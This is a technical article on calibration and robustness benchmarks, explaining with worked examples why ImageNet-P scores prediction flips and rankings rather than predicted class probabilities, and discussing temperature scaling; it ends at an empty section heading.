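# Why robustness benchmarks avoid predicted class probabilities: miscalibrated confidence and the comparison of neural networks

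## Confidence, calibration and robustness tests

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, works when its inputs are degraded by problems such as fog, electronic noise or camera movement. The network assigns a probability to every class it knows, so it might rate a photograph as 67% cat and 24% dog. These probabilities can show changes that don't affect the top answer. A fall from 67% to 51% under light fog, for example, would suggest damage even if "cat" still came first. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes a test, ImageNet-P, that scores only how the network ranks the classes. The paper briefly explains that it leaves out the probabilities because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their probabilities match the rate at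 which they are right. Assessing that reason requires several methods, many of them borrowed from weather forecasting.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores, called logits, one per class. They can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

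$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. For example, if the classes cat, dog and fox have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by the total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network's decision, or top-1 prediction, is the class with the highest probability, here cat. The network's confidence is the probability of that class, here 0.665.

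Only the differences between logits matter to the softmax. Adding 5 to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Stretching or shrinking the logits is another matter, and this is where the temperature comes in: a positive number $T$ by which one divides all the logits before applying the softmax. For the same image:

| Temperature | Logits divided by T | Cat | Dog | Fox |
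|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Cat stays ahead of dog and dog ahead of fox in every row, because dividing the logits by a positive number and then exponentiating them preserves their order. The accuracy is therefore the same at every temperature. The margins shrink as $T$ rises. The ratio of two probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so cat is 7.4 times as probable as dog at $T = 0.5$ but only 1.6 times as probable at $T = 2$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the confidence approaches $1/K$ (a third, in this case) as $T$ grows without bound, and approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero.

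A network's decisions therefore don't determine the scale of its confidence. Two networks could assign the same class to every photograph and still produce very different probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the trained network's logits unchanged. Temperature scaling chooses $T$ after training to make the probabilities fit held-out labelled data.

### What it means to be calibrated

Some of those possible confidences are better than others, and calibration is the usual standard for saying which. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. In the definition of Guo and colleagues, a network is perfectly calibrated if

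$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the decisions it makes at that confidence is correct. Out of 100 decisions at confidence 0.8, we would expect 80 to be correct.

Calibration is a much older idea than neural networks, and it applies only to a collection of predictions. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by the stated chance of rain. Fifteen of them put the chance between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight times, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were a little low. Nobody could have found this out from a single day. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) makes the same point about classifiers. A single prediction at 0.7 is off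 by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

The definition covers only the top class, so it is fairly undemanding. Silva Filho and colleagues describe two other versions, one that checks the probabilities of each class separately and one that requires all the probabilities together to match the observed frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines two models that give "no creature" the same top probability for the same picture but split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to act differently in the two cases, but top-class calibration does not distinguish between them. According to Lane, researchers still use this form most, and "calibrated" has that meaning here.

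A network is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Researchers draw a reliability diagram to see where along the confidence scale this happens. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so they first sort the predictions into bins by confidence. They then plot each bin's accuracy (vertical axis) against its average confidence (horizontal axis). A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence; the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) reverses the two. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images. Some researchers also place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average confidence, which can move a perfectly calibrated classifier's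 points off the diagonal by as much as half a bin's width.

### Expected calibration error

A diagram is awkward to put in a results table. The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence over the bins and weights each bin by its share of the predictions. With $n$ predictions sorted into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

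where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct decisions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence. Here are ten invented predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| above 0.5 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.233 |

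The lower bin holds four of the ten predictions and the upper bin holds six, so the ECE is $0.4 \times 0.050 + 0.6 \times 0.233 = 0.16$. The classifier is slightly underconfident when it is unsure and badly overconfident when it is sure. The absolute value in the formula keeps these two errors from cancelling. If the same ten predictions are put into a single bin, the errors partly cancel. Average confidence is then 0.72 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.12.

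Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call ECE the *estimated* calibration error, because it is estimated from a finite sample. They also warn that different numbers of bins can give very different values. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still defines ECE with the same formula.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. Suppose seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model predicts "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 70% of the time, but it does not distinguish the cat pictures from the others. For this reason, *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, recommends reporting a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration error.

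Two such rules are standard. The negative log-likelihood (also log-loss or cross-entropy) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The Brier score, which goes back to the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, is the average squared distance between the list of probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

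$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

Lower is better for both. In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. When there are only two classes, many authors include just one of them in the sum, which halves the score, so it is worth checking which form each paper uses before comparing results.

What makes a scoring rule proper is that nobody can expect to improve the score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better). For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probabilities are $q_k$ and the reported ones $s_k$, the expected score is

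$$\sum_k (s_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1 - q_k).$$

The second sum does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only if $s = q$. The expected negative log-likelihood splits similarly into the entropy of $q$ plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $s$, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when $s = q$.

Suppose the true chance of a cat is 0.8 and the only alternative is a dog. Reporting 0.8 for cat gives an expected Brier score of 0.32 and an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.50. An underconfident report of 0.6 raises these to 0.40 and 0.59, and an overconfident report of 0.99 raises them to 0.39 and 0.93. The two miscalibrated reports have similar Brier scores, but the overconfident one has a much higher negative log-likelihood.

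Because of this, the Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares, including those from the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast has the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score is infinite, while Dublin's is 0.587. A logarithmic score becomes infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to what then happens in even one case.

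Proper scores also measure more than calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example of ten predictions with a Brier score of 0.71. Calibration loss accounts for 0.19 of this, and would disappear if each list of predicted probabilities were replaced by the class frequencies observed among the cases that received it. The other 0.52 comes from giving the same probabilities to cases that belong to different classes, and this replacement would not remove it. A low score may therefore reflect good accuracy more than good calibration, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns.

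Dimitriadis and colleagues show that, with two classes, the plain error rate is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. The true probabilities achieve the best expected score, but so does any other prediction on the same side of one half, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score.

### Testing for robustness

Test-set accuracy usually means accuracy on images like those the network trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny-day photographs and then used in rain. The shift is called covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a cat photographed in the rain is still labeled a cat. *CNS-Bench* (2025) lists several sources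 of shifted images for benchmarks, namely photographs that people collected, ordinary photographs with synthetic corruptions, computer renderings, and pictures from text-to-image models.

The synthetic route is the one Hendrycks and Dietterich took. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity. The result is ImageNet-C. What it estimates is corruption robustness, the probability of a correct decision averaged over corruptions $c$:

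$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its true class. Much of the robustness literature studies something harsher, adversarial robustness, where an attacker who knows the classifier looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} \mathbb{P}(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

with $b$ a small limit on the size of the change. (Read literally, the formula picks one $\delta$ for all images; attacks generally look for a separate one for each.) An average and a worst case can come apart completely. If a classifier recognises a picture under nine out of ten small changes, it scores 0.9 on average and zero in the worst case. The dispute about probabilities concerns the average case, the ordinary bad weather of image recognition.

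For small changes Hendrycks and Dietterich define one more quantity, perturbation robustness, and it is the one behind ImageNet-P:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\mathbb{P}(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\bigr]$$

This measure compares the network's decision on the slightly changed image $\varepsilon(x)$ with its decision on the original image, and no longer with the true label $y$, so a network that classifies a cat as a fox in every frame counts as perfectly stable.

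This formula counts only whether a decision changes, so the confidence could fall from 0.95 to 0.45 without affecting the result. Using probabilities is attractive because they would reflect that fall. But calibration also depends on the data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) includes the data distribution in its definition of ECE, and the same network can have a small ECE on clear photographs and a large one on foggy ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) says this often happens to models calibrated before a covariate shift.

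Temperature also affects confidence. In the cat example, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowered the confidence from 0.665 to 0.506, although the image didn't change. Fog could lower it by the same amount, so it is unclear whether researchers can use the change in a network's probabilities to decide which of two networks is more robust.

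## The case for scoring decisions only

Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted class probabilities out of their scoring, and they justify this choice in one clause and one sentence of an appendix. The case for it is much stronger than such a short justification suggests, but it is easier to follow once the test has been described.

### Sequences of slightly changed photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P from the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is not used for training. They applied ten kinds of small change to each photograph: Gaussian noise, shot noise (graininess from the discrete nature of light), motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. Each kind of change produces a sequence of more than 30 frames.

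In eight of the ten kinds of sequence, each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before it. A translation sequence, for instance, slides the picture sideways one pixel at a time. In the other two, the noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph, and each later frame is that same photograph with new, faint noise added.

The changes are much milder than the fog and blur of ImageNet-C, and a person would give the same answer from the first frame to the last. A network that keeps changing its answer is therefore erratic, whether or not any of the answers is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust and could destabilise procedures that adjust an image step by step according to a network's output, such as repainting a photograph in the style of an artist. They discourage training on the benchmark's own perturbations and ask anyone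 who does to disclose it.

### From flips to a flip rate

The basic score is the flip probability, the share of steps in a sequence at which the decision changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, all made with perturbation $p$, it is

$$\text{FP}_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl(f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\bigr)$$

where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, $f$ returns the network's decision, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so three changes of decision give a flip probability of 0.1. A network that moves once from "cat" to "fox" and stays there has one flip. One that goes to "fox" and straight back to "cat" has two, so the score penalises dithering more than drift.

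Neighbouring frames in a noise sequence have unrelated noise, so comparing them would mix the effects of both noise samples. For these sequences, the formula instead compares each frame with the clean photograph, replacing $f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})$ with $f(x_1^{(i)})$.

Some perturbations are harder than others. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a flip probability of 30.06% under shot noise and only 4.89% under changes of brightness. In a plain average of AlexNet's ten values, the two kinds of noise and scaling would make up 55% of the total. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's flip probability by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, which gives the flip rate:

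$$\text{FR}_p = \frac{\text{FP}_p}{\text{FP}_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

The distance a perturbation moves the pixels looks like a poor measure of its difficulty. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) applied mild changes to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as a brightness change did (9.3 against 19.1 on the paper's distance measure), but it changed 21.7% of decisions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

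ImageNet-C also scores decisions. Its corruption error adds up a network's top-1 error rates over the five levels of severity and divides the sum by AlexNet's. A "relative" version first subtracts each network's error on clean images to measure only the decline caused by corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to do the same for flips. An unchanged image never flips against itself, so there is nothing to subtract.

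### The top-5 distance

A network can keep the same first choice while the classes ranked below it change places. Because some applications show users the top five classes, Hendrycks and Dietterich add a second score, the top-5 distance. Roughly, it adds up the number of places each of the five leading classes has moved, ignoring movement below sixth place.

Suppose a network ranks the classes in one frame as cat, dog, fox, wolf, lynx and coyote, in that order. In the next frame dog and cat have swapped places, and so have lynx and coyote:

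| Class | Rank in first frame | Rank in next frame | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lynx | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The distance is 3. It would still be 3 if lynx had dropped to 400th place, since a user who sees only the top five classes can't tell the difference. Reversing the top five gives a distance of 12. As with flips, the benchmark averages the distance over the frames, divides it by AlexNet's value for the same perturbation, and averages the results over the ten perturbations.

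An appendix sketches a score that covers all 1,000 classes and still uses only their ranking. It gives rank $i$ the weight $1/i$ and multiplies each change in weight by the weight itself. Swapping the first two classes then gives a score of 0.75, while swapping the 500th and 501st gives less than a ten-millionth.

### One clause about calibration

Just after defining the mean flip rate, Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that they do not "directly use predicted class probabilities due to differences in model calibration", citing Guo and colleagues (2017) for those differences. In the appendix, after describing the rank-weighted score, they mention class probabilities as an alternative but warn that using them could make models hard to compare, because some are more miscalibrated than others.

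"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" gives no experiment for either statement. It does not compute a probability-based score on ImageNet-P, so its results don't show how much the ranking of networks would have changed. The argument therefore rests on the mathematics of the softmax, which is solid, and on the weaker evidence that networks differ in calibration.

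### Why rescaling changes one kind of score and not the other

Changing the temperature $T$ never reorders the classes, as the cat, dog and fox example showed. The flip probability depends only on decisions and the top-5 distance only on rankings, so changing $T$ affects neither, even if $T$ differs from image to image. Corrections that add a separate constant to each class's logit can affect both, because they can reorder the classes.

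A change in confidence has no such protection. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-g/T)}$$

Suppose a perturbation cuts the gap at $T = 1$ from 2 to 1 in one network and from 2 to 1.5 in another. Neither network changes its decision, but the second is steadier because it loses only a quarter of its gap, while the first loses half.

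| Temperature | First network's confidence | Drop | Second network's confidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9997 to 0.9820 | 0.018 | 0.9997 to 0.9975 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.8808 to 0.7311 | 0.150 | 0.8808 to 0.8176 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.6225 to 0.5622 | 0.060 | 0.6225 to 0.5927 | 0.030 |

At any one temperature, the steadier second network has the smaller drop. But two networks can have logits of different scales. If training left the first network with logits four times as large, equivalent to $T = 0.25$, its confidence would fall by 0.018, compared with 0.063 for the second network at $T = 1$. The less steady network would then look more than three times as steady. With the first network at $T = 4$ and the second still at $T = 1$, the first would again have the smaller drop, though only slightly, at 0.060 against 0.063.

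The table also shows that the drop does not rise or fall steadily with temperature. At $T = 0.25$ the first network's confidence starts so close to 1 that losing half its lead barely lowers it. At $T = 4$ its confidence starts not far above one half, so it can't fall much further. The drop is largest in between, at about $T = 0.94$. So someone who knows that one network is more overconfident than another still doesn't know which way to correct the comparison.

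The effect of temperature also depends on the image. For an image on which the gap falls from 8 to 4, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increases the drop in confidence from 0.018 to 0.150. For the image in the table, on which the gap falls from 2 to 1, the same change reduces the drop from 0.150 to 0.060. No single correction factor for the network's score would undo both effects.

Entrants could also game a public benchmark that scores confidence. If a leaderboard ranked ImageNet classifiers by how little their confidence changes from frame to frame, an entrant could win by dividing all the logits by a very large number. Every class would then have a probability close to 1 in 1,000 on every frame, so the changes would almost disappear. The network's flip rate would not improve, because it would still make the same decisions.

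### What a flip reveals about the logits

One might object that a score which ignores the size of the logits throws away whatever they show about stability. That is only partly true. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin, the gap between the two highest logits on the clean image, and $\Delta$ is the list of changes that the perturbation makes to the logits. The proof is short. For another class to overtake the leader, the leader's fall and the challenger's rise must together cover at least the margin. The sum of two such movements is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $\Delta$.

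For example, if cat leads dog by 2, a disturbance could lower cat's logit by 1 and raise dog's by 1. The length of $\Delta$ is then $\sqrt{2}$, the right-hand side is exactly 2, and the two classes tie. Dividing all the logits by $T$ divides both sides of the inequality by $T$, so the condition doesn't change. A flip therefore depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the network's lead, which means the same thing in every network, whatever the scale of its logits.

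The flip probability is also a limiting case of a probability-based score. Suppose a score measures how much the probability of the first frame's top class changes in the next frame. As $T$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 1 in the first frame. In the second frame, it approaches 1 if the decision is unchanged and 0 if it has flipped (ignoring ties), so the average change approaches the flip probability. Scoring decisions therefore amounts to comparing probabilities after setting every network to the same extreme temperature.

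The drawback is that the flip score is the same for both networks in the worked example, since neither changes its prediction. A defender of the score has to argue that a benchmark uses many images, and that on some of them the lead is small enough for the weaker network's prediction to flip.

### Two scores on the same networks

Before ImageNet-P, Azulay and Weiss (2018) compared the two kinds of score in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They showed networks 1,000 ImageNet photographs and moved or resized each by one pixel. They recorded how often the decision changed and, separately, the average change in the probability of the class ranked highest in the first frame.

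They kept both scores on purpose. They note that the first, the flip count, stays the same under any monotonic transformation of the network's output. The second, the average change in probability, helps interpret a high flip count. If two classes are almost tied, a tiny change is enough to reverse them, so a high flip count might only reflect many near-ties. A large average change in probability makes that explanation unlikely.

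In one of their tests they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel. These are the results for three networks from the same software package:

| Network | Decisions changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18% | 0.060 |
| DenseNet121 | 19% | 0.079 |
| ResNet50 | 20% | 0.086 |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. ResNet50 flips about 11% more often than VGG16, but its probabilities move 43% more. In another test, which shifted a crop of the photograph, VGG16 and ResNet50 changed places between the two scores, though by margins too small to mean much (6.2% against 6.1% of decisions, and 0.038 against 0.040 in probability). Such a pattern could come from differences in the scale of the logits or from real differences in how far the networks' outputs move. The two columns alone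 can't separate these explanations, which is roughly what worried Hendrycks and Dietterich. But the three networks fall in nearly the same order on both scores, so these results don't suggest that using probabilities would have badly distorted the ranking.

### What the flip scores found

Networks turned out to be less stable than their accuracy suggested. ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, changed its decision on 15.6% of adjacent frames when the picture was growing or shrinking slightly. Larger and newer designs did better:

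| Network | Error on clean images | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 66.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 52.4% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 43.2% | 65.9% |

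ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 make the same number of errors on clean images, but DenseNet-161's predictions flip noticeably less often. So the flip rate reveals a difference between the networks that accuracy misses, without using predicted probabilities.

The two stability scores can give conflicting results. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation, a technique that standardises the signals inside a network, made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. Its top-5 distance worsened from 78.6% to 80.5%, but its mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9% to 65.1%. Scoring only decisions removes the problem of scale, but researchers still have to choose which decisions to count.

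### Who took up the flip scores

Other researchers adopted them quickly. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images. The largest had a mean flip rate of 27.8%, compared with the previous best of 43.2%. Of two networks with the same design, the one trained only on ImageNet had a rate of 46.1% and the one also trained on the Instagram images had a rate of 38.8%. Because these two differed only in their training data, Orhan could attribute the improvement to the data.

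*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared the mean flip probability of 49 architectures under matched training settings, reversing its sign so that higher was better. ResNeXt-101 came first, as it had in the original paper, followed by WideResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

Researchers have also used the mean flip rate to compare ways of training a single architecture. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested ten versions of ResNet-50 in *NoisyMix*. Ordinary training gave a rate of 58.0%, the same figure that Hendrycks and Dietterich had found. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 78.6% but left the flip rate at 58.6%. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, lowered the rate to 37.6%, and the new method, NoisyMix, lowered it to 28.5%. NoisyMix adds noise during training, so part of this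 gain might have come from training on noise similar to that in the test. Erichson and colleagues therefore recomputed the rate without the noise sequences, and NoisyMix's rate rose only to 29.7%. They report calibration separately, on other images.

The widest set of results comes from Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. They ran ImageNet-P on many newer networks and reported expected calibration error in a separate table. Among the networks trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, VOLO-D5 had the lowest mean flip rate, 19.45%, but also the highest calibration error on ImageNet-C, 2.28 times AlexNet's. This illustrates the case for decision-only scoring well, because the network with the most stable decisions also had the least trustworthy probabilities on corrupted images.

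The ResNet-50 in the same survey is more accurate than the original, classifying 80.1% of clean images correctly. Its predictions flip less than the 2019 version's (48.1% against 58.0%), but its top-5 distance is much worse (95.4% against 78.3%). This may be because newer training recipes leave the classes below the first nearly tied, so that they change places easily, but that is a guess. If so, the top-5 distance still depends on how a training recipe treats unlikely classes, even though the temperature doesn't affect it.

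### Robustness tests in 2026

Recent work still mostly scores decisions, even for systems quite different from the classifiers of 2019. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It measures the share of all altered images that change the answer, called the "instance flip rate", and the share of original images for which at least one alteration changes the answer. The second share can be far higher. If 100 images each have ten altered versions, and exactly one version changes the answer for 30 of the images, the first share is 3% and the second is 30%.

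Other tests also check predictions against the correct answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) separates harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, from helpful flips, where a wrong answer becomes right. On MMBench, a standard set of questions, mild corruptions caused an average of 1.79% harmful and 1.05% helpful flips, while severe corruptions caused 6.33% harmful and 1.78% helpful flips. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) makes the same split for models that find the right button or field on a computer screen. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, all of which ImageNet-P would count as instability. Of these flips, 378 were harmful and 320 were helpful, so the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

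Flip counts also help to check whether a version of a network that needs less computation still behaves like the original. In *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), rotating the image changed 4.7% of the decisions of ViT-Base, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). The figure was 4.6% with the lightest pruning and 45.3% with the heaviest.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* uses the small-image versions of both benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, but doesn't count flips. It tries to predict the loss of accuracy, which again depends only on decisions. It uses calibration errors, measured on the original training images, only as possible predictors of that loss.

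The continued use of flip counts is weak evidence that researchers accept the calibration argument. When a model answers in words, its answers are easier to compare than its probabilities, so flip counts would be convenient whether or not researchers accepted the argument.

Kalita and Singh are an exception because they use probabilities. They apply six mild changes to each image, then record the share of changes that leave the decision the same and the average change in confidence. Their consistency score is the average of that share and one minus the confidence change. As they acknowledge, the confidence part compares the highest probability before and after, whichever class holds it, so a network that switches from 90% cat to 90% fox shows no change. It also depends on the temperature $T$. As $T$ approaches zero, every confidence approaches 1 and the measured change disappears, even for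 a network whose decisions change constantly.

On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh's four convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, had consistency scores between 0.911 and 0.936, while their three vision transformers scored between 0.945 and 0.961. They warn that such scores are not comparable across architectures without qualification, though they don't attribute this to calibration. The transformers also kept their decisions more often, in 94.3 to 95.9% of cases against 89.6 to 92.9% for the convolutional networks, so at least part of the difference is real when judged by decisions alone.

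## The case for rescaling probabilities before comparing them

When networks' logits have different scales, researchers can either leave out the predicted probabilities or find each network's best temperature and rescale its logits before scoring it. The argument for rescaling is that probabilities can be compared as long as no network at a good temperature is compared with one at a bad temperature.

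Rescaling would defeat the trick of dividing all the logits by a huge number to make the confidence look steady. Dividing the logits by 1,000 also divides the best temperature by 1,000, so the rescaled probabilities don't change. Rescaling also cancels any stretch in the logits that training produced by accident.

### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues keep the temperature at 1 during training. Afterwards they leave the network as it is and choose the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on $n$ held-out labelled images:

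$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T > 0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}(T)$ is the probability of image $i$'s true class after dividing the logits by $T$. The images have to be held out from training because a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, so even extreme confidence looks justified on them. Rescaling doesn't change which class the network predicts, so accuracy stays the same.

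Suppose a network classifies ten held-out pictures as cats or dogs. Its two logits differ by 4 on six of the pictures, and it classifies five of those correctly. They differ by 2 on the other four, and it classifies three of those correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, but its average confidence at temperature $T = 1$ is 94%.

| Temperature | Confidence, gap of 4 | Confidence, gap of 2 | Actual loss | Expected loss |
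|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.662 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.452 |
| 2.32 | 0.849 | 0.703 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.661 | 0.506 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.528 | 0.614 |

The actual loss is the average negative log-likelihood on the ten pictures. The expected loss is what that average would be if the labels followed the network's probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the two are equal at the best temperature. The temperature is too low if the actual loss is higher than the expected loss, and too high if it is lower.

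The best temperature must lie between 2 and 3, and bisection can find it. At 2.5 the expected loss (0.519) is above the actual loss (0.499), so the temperature is too high. At 2.25 the expected loss (0.489) is below the actual loss (0.498), so it is too low. Halving the interval a few more times gives 2.32. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of post-hoc calibration methods, also uses bisection and describes temperature scaling as the most widely used method for problems with many classes. Guo and colleagues used a different search, which took about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

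After the fit, the network's average confidence is 79%, very close to its accuracy, but the match is less exact within each group. It classifies about 83% of the wide-gap pictures correctly, with a confidence of 84.9%, and about 75% of the narrow-gap pictures, with a confidence of 70.3%. It is still slightly overconfident on the first group and is now underconfident on the second, and a single temperature can't correct both errors.

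The search can't get stuck in a false minimum, because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is exactly one best temperature if the network gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets none wrong, every reduction in temperature lowers the loss, and the fitted temperature goes to zero. This is a danger with a small held-out set, and it would make the network more overconfident. To prevent it, they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing.

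How many held-out images does this take? *The Verification Tax* (2026) treats the case of two outcomes and gives the approximate standard error of the fitted temperature for a network whose true best temperature is 1:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{T}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m \, \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2\right]}}$$

where $m$ is the number of predictions and $p$ their confidence. With 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, this comes to about 0.05. An error of that size hardly matters, because the loss is very flat near its minimum: in the table, moving from 2.32 all the way to 3 adds only 0.008. *The Verification Tax* estimates that fitting a temperature takes about 20 times less data than estimating ECE. It also says that rare errors make the temperature easier to estimate, but its formula implies the opposite for very accurate networks. At a confidence of 0.999, the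 same 1,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.14. This fits with what happens when there are no errors at all.

### The calibrated log-likelihood

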